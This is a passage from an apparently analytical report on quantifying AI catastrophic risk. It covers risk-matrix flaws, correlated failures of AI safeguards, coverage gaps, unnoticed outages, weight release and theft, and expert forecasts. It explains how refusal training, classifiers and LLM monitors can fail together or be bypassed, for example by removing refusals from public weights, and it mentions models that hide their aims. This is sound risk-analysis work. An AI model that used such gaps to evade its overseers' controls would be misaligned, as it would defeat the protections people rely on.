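The last three rows of the table fall in the top band, which has no upper limit, so a little over a thousand deaths and a billion deaths get the same score. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel found the same problem in the oil industry, according to JPT's 2014 summary of their work, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*. A matrix whose top band starts at $20 million treats a $20 million loss like a $50 billion one, which is roughly what the 2010 Macondo blowout cost BP.

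Raising the threshold for the top severity band only helps distinguish events that fall below the new threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a severity scale whose top band started above a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing harm at that level within five years. Most of the risks could therefore fall in a single band, which would not distinguish a million deaths from the end of humanity. The band also gives $100 billion of damage with no deaths the same score as a million deaths.

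### What the scores hide about controls

These faults also distort the comparison between inherent and residual scores. Suppose vaccines and early warning would reduce deaths from the global pandemic from a billion to 10,000. The impact rating would stay at 5 and the score at 10, so the register would show no benefit from these measures.

Reductions in likelihood are also hard to read from the scores. In the earlier example of a company with three controls, the yearly chance fell by a factor of 1,000, but the score only fell from 15 to 5. The size of the fall also depends on where the band edges happen to be. For an event with impact 5:

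- reducing the likelihood from 24% to 2.4% lowers the score from 20 to 15
- reducing the likelihood from 1.1% to 0.9% lowers the score from 15 to 10

Both changes take five points off the score, although one control removes nine tenths of the risk and the other less than a fifth. Cox concluded that organisations cannot use these categories to allocate money effectively among countermeasures. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it compared its filters with its monitoring by the points each removed.

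### Scoring direction and verbal labels

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 papers that recommended risk matrices and demonstrated their use. In 25 of them a higher number meant a worse rating, and in the other five a lower number did. This choice should not affect the ranking, but it can. On ascending five-point scales, a rare catastrophe with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5, and a moderate event with 3 for both scores 9, so the moderate event has priority. Reversing the scales changes the catastrophe's ratings to 5 and 1 and leaves the moderate event's unchanged. The products are still 5 and 9, but the lower product is now worse, so the catastrophe has priority.

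The three researchers also varied the limits of the categories. They found that a small change could greatly alter the ranking under some scoring schemes, and there is no established rule for choosing the limits.

Words leave even more room for disagreement. Krisper asks how a "very low chance" differs from a "remote chance", and reports that people tend to misinterpret probabilities even when a scale defines them exactly. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment, which warns of "significant variation between raters". They also cite *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (Hubbard and Evans, 2010), which argued against all the common methods of scoring risks by judgement.

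Multiplying the numbers attached to the words conceals such differences, because a score of 5 carries no record of how anyone interpreted the scale.

### Detectability as a third factor

Some methods multiply in a rating for how hard an event is to notice. Engineers do this in failure mode and effects analysis, a standard way of examining how parts of a product can fail. One AI developer does it in the scheme that runs from 1 to 64. The company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, expands the calculation to:

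risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The formula has no separate term for the number of people harmed. The researchers gave the framework 0% for defining its methodology because it does not make clear how the company rates each component.

Krisper objects that when a score multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, easier detection can greatly reduce it without making the hazard any less severe. Suppose each factor has a rating from 1 to 4, where an observability of 4 means hardest to notice. An epidemic with likelihood 2, severity 4 and observability 1 scores 8. A hidden software fault with likelihood 2, severity 2 and observability 3 scores 12. The fault ranks higher because it is harder to notice, even though it is less severe than the epidemic and no more likely.

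Detecting an event helps only if someone can still prevent it or limit the damage. In that case, detection already reduces the likelihood or the severity, so an assessor who also multiplies by detectability counts the benefit twice. The account monitoring in the earlier example would first cut the likelihood to a tenth, then lower the score again because monitored misuse is easier to detect. Krisper notes that many methods leave out detectability for this reason.

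### The defence of matrices and the logarithmic repair

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematical criticism but see a different use for them. Julian Talbot (2018), a writer on risk management, finds them effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data, but warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues would also use matrices to start a discussion about what could go wrong, but would not let the result determine the decision. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis in petroleum engineering, argues that companies should replace them with quantitative decision analysis because their flaws are inherent in their structure.

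The evidence that matrices help people understand risks is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, using invented flood risks and the UK's likelihood bands. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix did no better at comparing risks than people who read a short paragraph, with 7.60 and 7.21 correct answers out of 18. In the second, the researchers told everyone that each step on the scale was five times the one before. People who saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 averaged 7.61 correct answers, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 averaged 10.39. The second set of labels helped considerably, but people who saw it still got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

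Labels that grow by a constant factor also suggest a way to repair the arithmetic. If every band on both axes is five times the one before, the ranks are logarithms of the quantities, and multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms:

log(expected deaths) = log(likelihood) + log(deaths)

An assessor should therefore add the ranks instead of multiplying them. Car makers do this when they assess hazards under the safety standard ISO 26262, whose ratings for severity, exposure and controllability are roughly logarithmic.

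The repair also needs more bands at the top. The UK's bands for deaths already rise about fivefold, so continuing them past 1,000 would put 10,000 deaths in band 6 and a billion in band 13. The four events in the earlier table would then have these scores:

| Event | Sum of ranks | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack | 4 + 3 = 7 | 10 |
| Small outbreak | 2 + 5 = 7 | 9.9 |
| Large outbreak | 2 + 6 = 8 | 90 |
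| Global pandemic | 2 + 13 = 15 | 9 million |

The order is now correct, and the two tied events have almost the same expected toll. The sums are still imprecise because each band covers a factor of five. The expected tolls of two events with the same sum can differ by a factor of up to 25, and events whose sums differ by one may be in the wrong order. If the sums differ by two or more, the order is correct, provided that the assessor has put both events in the right bands and neither band is open-ended.

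*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the idea to AI, with likelihood levels that differ by factors of ten and severity levels that run up to "Globally Catastrophic". Its scale separates a chance of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 2 million, while the UK grid puts both in the same band. This matters for residual risks because good controls should push them into that grid's lowest band.

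However, whichever scale assessors use, they still have to estimate the likelihood and the death toll. Anthropic's highest and lowest estimates for novel weapons, for instance, are nearly four bands apart, with each band covering a fivefold range. Even a probability that can be calculated exactly can be put at the wrong level. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* illustrates its likelihood levels with games of chance, and it lists rolling a double six three times in a row under chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The actual chance is 1 in 46,656.

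The likelihood of AI misuse is hard to estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because what a frontier model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the other systems connected to it. To estimate the residual likelihood, meaning the likelihood after controls, an assessor also needs to know how likely each control is to fail and have some idea of whether the controls would fail together.

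## How failing controls change the estimate

The company in the invented example claims that only one attempt in a thousand gets past its three controls, which leaves a risk of 0.002% a year. This estimate is correct only if the reasoning behind each control's 10% failure probability is sound and the controls fail independently, operate on every conversation and are running when an attacker arrives. Relaxing one assumption at a time shows how much of the claimed reduction depends on it.

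### Failures that the controls share

Two controls are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other any more likely. Independence is doubtful in the example, because a dangerous request that looks like legitimate research might get past the refusal training, the classifier and the monitoring for the same reason.

Engineers call a fault that disables several controls at once a common-cause failure. They often measure it with the beta factor, the share of each component's failures that comes from causes affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the beta-factor model as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

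Suppose that beta is 10%. Each control still misses 10% of attempts, but one percentage point of that consists of attempts that all three miss. The other nine points are independent. The fraction of attempts that gets through is then:

0.01 + (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09) = 0.01 + 0.0007 = 0.0107

The yearly risk is 2% × 0.0107, or about 0.021%, nearly eleven times the claimed figure. The register's score would stay at 5.

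More than nine tenths of the new risk comes from the shared failures. A fourth control with the same 10% failure probability would cut the risk by 90% if all four were independent, but by only 6% if it shared the common weakness.

The result depends heavily on beta:

| Share of each control's failures common to all three | Fraction getting through | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 | 0.002% |
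| 1% | 0.002 | 0.004% |
| 10% | 0.011 | 0.021% |
| 30% | 0.030 | 0.061% |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.10% |
| 100% | 0.100 | 0.20% |

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives a typical range of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values for components that share their design, environment or maintenance. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a scoring method for digital controls in nuclear plants that reaches 30% when a system gets the worst rating on every factor.

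Beta is also harder to measure than the failure probability. Engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how many of those failures are shared, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). Similarly, an AI company that tests each filter separately may have good evidence for the 10% failure probability but none that the filters fail independently.

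### Evidence on whether AI safeguards fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that if ten safety techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they always occur together. To see which is closer to the truth, they judged which of seven possible failure conditions would defeat each of seven techniques for making models safe through training or design.

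Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods. Two of these train a model on feedback, from people in one case and from another AI system in the other. The third, weak-to-strong generalisation, uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- capabilities that become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- models that learn early in training to hide their real aims
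- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in general
- tasks that are about as hard to check as to do
- models that extend their safety training to new situations in dangerous ways

Other combinations share fewer of these conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, these two share only the last condition, although nobody has yet shown debate working in a leading model.

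The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement. They rate iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but say in the text that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring, so of the example's three controls, the analysis applies mainly to refusal training. Estimating beta from a list of shared weaknesses would also require knowing how often each condition arises.

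*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to measuring directly how often controls fail together. Two language models checking the actions of AI agents each missed 10.5% of the cases they should have blocked, and both missed 5.2%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. When a model was paired with a set of fixed rules, their misses were close to independent. The study did not include attackers who adapted to the checks, so the overlap could be larger under attack.

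Companies often use language models as classifiers and monitors, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. This suggests that buying a classifier from another developer may add less protection than it seems to.

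Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group, adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

The same study tested models as judges of other models' answers. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor might also be too lenient towards a model that resembles it, though the study covered exam questions, not dangerous behaviour.

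Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions both had got wrong. These agreement rates are not values of beta, because they cover only cases where both models failed. A risk register needs the chance that both controls fail, for whatever reason.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often a whole group of models fails together. All 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of language models predicted about 2%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number, but Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails together.

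In the example, each of the three controls misses 1,000 of 10,000 attempts, so if they were independent, any two would both miss 100 and all three would miss ten. Suppose tests of each pair find exactly 100 shared misses. All three controls could still miss 100 attempts, if every pair misses the same ones, or none, if each pair misses completely different ones. The company could therefore test every pair, find no sign of dependence and still underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

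The overlap also varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. On a different set of 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, although most of the other models it tested were at about 0.90. An assessor therefore cannot use a figure from exams or forecasts for weapons filters.

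Extra layers can still help when their errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. When any one filter can block a request, a harmful request gets through only if every filter misses it, so adding filters can help even if they make many of the same mistakes. It also blocks more harmless requests.

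### Use that the controls do not cover

A failure probability of 10% applies only where a control operates. Suppose that 5% of the use of the model bypasses all three controls and that attackers are spread evenly across all use. Every attempt in the uncovered 5% gets through, and the usual fraction of the rest does. With independent controls the total is:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.051

If a tenth of each control's failures are also shared, the total is:

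0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0107) = 0.060

The yearly risk is then about 0.12%, or 60 times the claimed figure. Over two years, the risk is just high enough to reach the second likelihood band, which raises the score from 5 to 10. Even perfect controls on the covered 95% would only lower the yearly risk to 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the same 5% escapes every control. To escape refusal training, these users would need a version of the model without it. If they have the ordinary model and escape only the classifier and the monitoring, refusal training still stops nine in ten of their attempts. The fraction of all attempts getting through is then about 0.006, if the controls are otherwise independent. If these users escape only the classifier, the fraction is less than 0.0015. A register that lists coverage separately for each control would not show whether the same users escape more than one.

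The estimate also depends on how many of the attackers' attempts go through the uncovered part, which is harder to measure than the share of all traffic that does. Anthropic's biological filters, for example, were off for many contractors' chats, and a company might reasonably expect fewer attackers among contractors than among the public. But attackers have a reason to look for gaps. If 20% of attempts go through the uncovered 5% of use, the fraction getting through rises to 0.21 and the yearly risk to about 0.4%. If every attacker finds the gap, the risk returns to 2%.

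### Controls that stop working unnoticed

A control can also be switched off even though, on paper, it covers all use. Fault tree analysis, which diagrams how combinations of failures lead to an accident, has a standard model for components whose failures go unnoticed until someone tests them. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) calls this type "dormant".

If such a failure is equally likely at any moment, it happens on average halfway between two checks. The control is then out of action for half the interval, so its average unavailability is roughly:

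failure rate × interval between checks ÷ 2

If the classifier stops working once every five years on average (0.2 times a year), it will be out of action about 0.8% of the time with monthly checks (0.2 × 1/12 ÷ 2) and 10% of the time with yearly checks (0.2 × 1 ÷ 2). The 10% figure is slightly too high, because a classifier that is already off cannot fail again, but it is close enough for this purpose.

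The effect on the example depends on what the outage disables. The table starts from independent controls with full coverage:

| | Monthly checks | Yearly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time out of action | 0.8% | 10% |
| Yearly risk if only the classifier goes down | 0.0022% | 0.0038% |
| Yearly risk if one fault disables all three controls | 0.019% | 0.20% |

When only the classifier fails, the other two controls limit the damage, and the risk stays just under double the claimed figure even if checks happen only once a year. A fault that disables all three controls, such as a software update that connects customers to an unprotected test version of the model, raises the risk about a hundredfold if nobody checks for a year. Monthly checks would remove most of that increase, even though they wouldn't make any control more accurate.

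Checks find only the failures they test for. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) distinguishes three kinds of failure: those that automatic diagnostics detect at once, those that only a periodic test reveals, and those that people discover only when they need the control. In a weapons filter, people discover the third kind during an attack.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add a separate term for defects that the tests miss, which does not depend on how often the tests run. If the classifier has a 3% chance of such a defect, it is unavailable 3.8% of the time with monthly checks and at least 3% of the time even with daily checks. A test that catches more of these defects would therefore help more than running the current one more often.

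The formula also assumes a constant failure rate. That suits a valve that may stick at any time, but a filter is more likely to fail when someone changes the software around it. A company that updates its systems every week should therefore check the filter after each update as well as on fixed dates. Attackers may not arrive at random either. Someone who keeps trying will eventually encounter an outage, although a short one may not last long enough to complete a pathway that takes several weeks.

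### Errors in the argument for the controls

Shared failures, gaps and outages are problems that an assessor can put into the calculation after thinking of them. The calculation may also be wrong in a way that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that any published risk estimate is really the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the argument behind the estimate is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

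P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

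The effect is also large in the invented example. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the whole argument for the controls is wrong, and that in this case they stop nothing and the original 2% applies:

(0.95 × 0.002%) + (0.05 × 2%) = 0.0019% + 0.1% = 0.1019%

This is 51 times the claimed risk. About 98% of the total comes from the chance of being wrong, which also made up most of the total in the earlier calculation for Anthropic's Claim 1.

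Using the full 2% is pessimistic, because a flawed argument does not make the controls useless. If the three controls together still reduced the risk as much as one was supposed to, the second term would be 0.05 × 0.2%, or 0.01%. The total would then be about six times the claimed risk instead of 51 times.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the example, the theory might be wrong about how much technical help an attacker needs, the model might leave out a way of reaching the AI system, and the calculation might count refusal training twice. An assessor who is 98% confident that each of the three is sound should be only about 94% confident in the whole argument (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98).

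Experts make serious errors even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Physicists also worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. A key part of its safety report was an estimate that the chance was below two in a billion per year. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to notice. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, but experts had relied on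 a faulty argument for years.

Arguments about AI controls may be more fragile than this, because the methods are newer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan compared safety cases for frontier AI with those in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They found that the AI cases focus on whether a finished model is safe to release, and much less on decisions made during its development. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believe.

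### Whether the 5% is only a guess

The 5% is a guess with no better basis than the figures it corrects, because nobody can count how many arguments like this one have turned out to be wrong. But leaving the term out amounts to guessing that the chance of error is zero.

The formula is also useful without an exact value for the chance that the argument is wrong. If the yearly risk is 2% when the argument is wrong, even a 0.1% chance of error adds 0.002%, which doubles the claimed figure. The company therefore needs to be more than 99.9% sure of its argument for 0.002% to be even roughly right. A critic doesn't have to defend a 5% chance of error, because a 1% chance makes the risk eleven times the claimed figure.

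Ord and colleagues used the same method on the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. To stay within that limit, even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could claim this without a further argument.

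Error rates in other work give a rough guide. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors. Many of these errors are too small to overturn a conclusion, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction. These rates make 0.1% look optimistic for AI controls, though they do not establish 5%.

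*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the more practical reply that risk managers often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, and must use them when doing nothing is also a choice. An AI company that must decide whether to release a model is in that position.

When the claimed risk is 0.002%, doubts about the argument nearly always raise the estimate, because there is very little room below it and a great deal above. For a risk near 50%, more uncertainty could just as easily lower the estimate. The 2% is itself uncertain, and if it is too high, every figure in the example should fall with it.

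Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may also be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the company's figure should stand, the remaining 10% raises the yearly risk from 0.002% to about 0.012%.

The chance of error never disappears, but a second argument can reduce it. One study of the CERN accelerator argued that any black holes it created would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge as the dangerous scenario required, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out fast-growing ones. Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. If the AI company had a second, fully independent argument for its controls, also with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 0.25%. The added risk would then fall from 0.1% to 0.005%. Two arguments based on the same test results would not reduce the risk this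 much, since one bad test could undermine both.

Shared failures and gaps in coverage are among the ways the original argument could be wrong. An assessor who has already corrected for them should therefore lower the 5%, rather than simply add the 0.1% to the earlier corrections.

### When the model's weights are public

All these calculations assume that the company runs the model on its own computers. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy elsewhere. The classifier and the account monitoring are separate systems on the company's servers, which a person running a private copy never contacts. For that use, both controls have zero coverage and a failure probability of 100%.

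Refusal training is part of the weights, so any copy of them includes it. If it still missed only one attempt in ten, the yearly risk would be 2% × 0.1 × 1 × 1, or 0.2%. But someone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. An attacker who does this faces none of the three controls, which puts the risk back at 2%. An assessor would need evidence that refusal training survives deliberate tampering before lowering the estimate because of it, and tests on the company's own service cannot provide that evidence.

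Defences outside the company still work after a release, but the 2% already allows for them.

Releasing a model's weights also differs from an outage because nobody can reverse it. A company that finds its classifier switched off can turn it back on, so the classifier's average unavailability depends on how soon someone notices. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot recall the copies or add a filter to them. If it later discovers that the model is more dangerous than it thought, the higher risk estimate applies to every copy.

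Theft has the same effect without the company's consent and possibly without its knowledge. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the attackers in the example have access to stolen weights throughout a given year. That adds 3% × 2%, or 0.06%, to the yearly risk, which is 30 times the total risk the company claims with all its controls in place. Weight security therefore needs its own entry in the register, because the other three controls depend on it.

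## What expert estimates say about likelihood and safeguards

The calculations so far used an invented yearly risk of 2%. Nobody can work out that figure for a real model by counting past catastrophes, so analysts ask experts to estimate it. Regulators in other fields also rely on this practice, called expert elicitation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses it to estimate the risks of power plants (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025).

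Experts have little to reason from when they estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe in a single step. Analysts therefore divide the question into smaller ones, some of which have relevant data.

### From a threat pathway to a probability

The first step is to describe how the catastrophe would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six kinds of catastrophe, tracing each from a hazard, such as a model's knowledge of weapons, to an event and its consequences. It does not assign probabilities to these pathways. To add them, analysts ask how many people might attempt an attack, how often they would try, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm would follow.

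*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a protocol in which experts give, for each question, a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss one another's figures and reasons, and then answer alone again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets people learn from the group without having to agree with it.

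A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the ranges. It draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. The middle result is the central estimate, and the spread of results shows how uncertain that estimate is.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this approach to "lone wolf" attacks, in which one to five people cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti based the values on case studies, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists. The second column of figures assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps people plan attacks. Brackets show 90% ranges.

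| Step | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Share who try each year, depending on training | 0.01–0.3 per million | 0.02–0.3 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths if it happens | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |
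| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Multiplying the central figures does not exactly reproduce the simulation's result, because the simulation combines whole ranges. All the figures describe the risk before any new safeguards, so they correspond roughly to an inherent score.

AI help multiplies the central estimate by seven, but the range around the baseline covers a factor of 70. The sevenfold increase is still informative because both estimates share most of their assumptions. If Righetti overestimated the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, for example, both estimates are too high by the same factor and the ratio between them doesn't change. The estimates themselves are much less certain than the ratio. Over the UK grid's two-year period, the estimate with AI help could fall in the second, third or fourth likelihood band.

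Six subject specialists and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, close to Righetti's. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who review a finished model may move their own estimates towards it, which may explain some of the agreement.

### A forecast before and after safeguards

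Few published estimates cover the same catastrophe both before and after controls. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that does. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached various capabilities and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

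In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Experts forecast that safeguards would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The abstract gives the 1.5% and 0.4% figures but omits the 1.25%, so a reader could easily assume that safeguards reduced the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

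The UK grid, with an impact of 5, gives these scores:

| Condition | Median yearly estimate | Chance over two years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 0.6% | 10 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 2.5% | 15 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.8% | 10 |

The safeguards remove 0.85 points of risk. That is 68% of the absolute risk (1.25 points) and 89% of the marginal risk, which is the increase due to AI (0.95 points). A company could quote either percentage from the same answers, so it needs to say which risk it means.

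An AI developer cannot take credit for the whole reduction either, because some of the safeguards behind the 0.4% estimate are outside its control. A developer can keep its frontier models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past their refusals. But the estimate also depends on a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

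The experts also had to assume that the measures were in place, which an assessor would have to check. HM Treasury's definition of residual risk likewise includes an assumption that needs checking. The experts could allow for some jailbreaks succeeding, but the 0.4% figure does not apply to a company whose filters are off for part of its traffic.

### How benchmark results become probabilities

The epidemic study asked about whole catastrophes. Murray and colleagues, a team from SaferAI and other organisations, instead built nine detailed models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates economic damage from four quantities:

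expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers also calculated an attack's chance of success by multiplying probabilities. They divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every stage. Experts estimated the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before, so the calculation does not require the stages to be independent.

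The researchers first used crime data, case studies and industry reports to estimate all these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. They then took tasks from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For each chosen task, they asked experts to suppose that a model could solve every task up to that difficulty, then to estimate how many attackers there would be or how likely a stage would be to succeed.

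Experts convert test scores into probabilities using their judgement rather than a formula. The benchmark gives them a common description of what the AI can do. Once they have estimated a probability for every level of the benchmark, an analyst can use a new model's score to look up the matching estimate without asking them again, at least until models can solve the hardest task.

An invented example shows how the factors combine. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 12 attempts each, an 8% chance of success and $1.1 million per success, the expected damage rises to about $127 million. That is about two and a half times as high, although no single factor increases by more than 60%.

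The researchers assumed that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, so their results are estimates before safeguards. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. In the example, attackers without access would still cause the original $50 million of damage, so the factor should apply only to the extra $77 million. If safeguards kept AI help from nine in ten attackers, the total would be roughly $58 million. That share would have to come from tests of the safeguards, because these cyber models contain no information about it.

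The method takes a lot of expert time. Ten factors at five levels of difficulty can require 50 sets of answers from each person in every round. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine accepted, and they provided estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies.

For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures. On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, these differences compounded, and the human estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the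 simulated one.

AI systems of about October 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The apparent fall is partly a product of the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower an average even if the best guess stays the same. The researchers calculated averages for quantities as:

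average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the most likely value is 1, a range from 0.5 to 19.5 has an average of 4, while a range from 0.5 to 1.5 has an average of 1. Leaving out the extreme cases therefore makes the risk seem lower.

Human experts also had difficulty. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts who disagreed most with the group gave the widest ranges, as people aware of their own uncertainty might. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

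### How accurate the forecasters are

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe, but the outcomes of some related forecasts are already known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

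| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |

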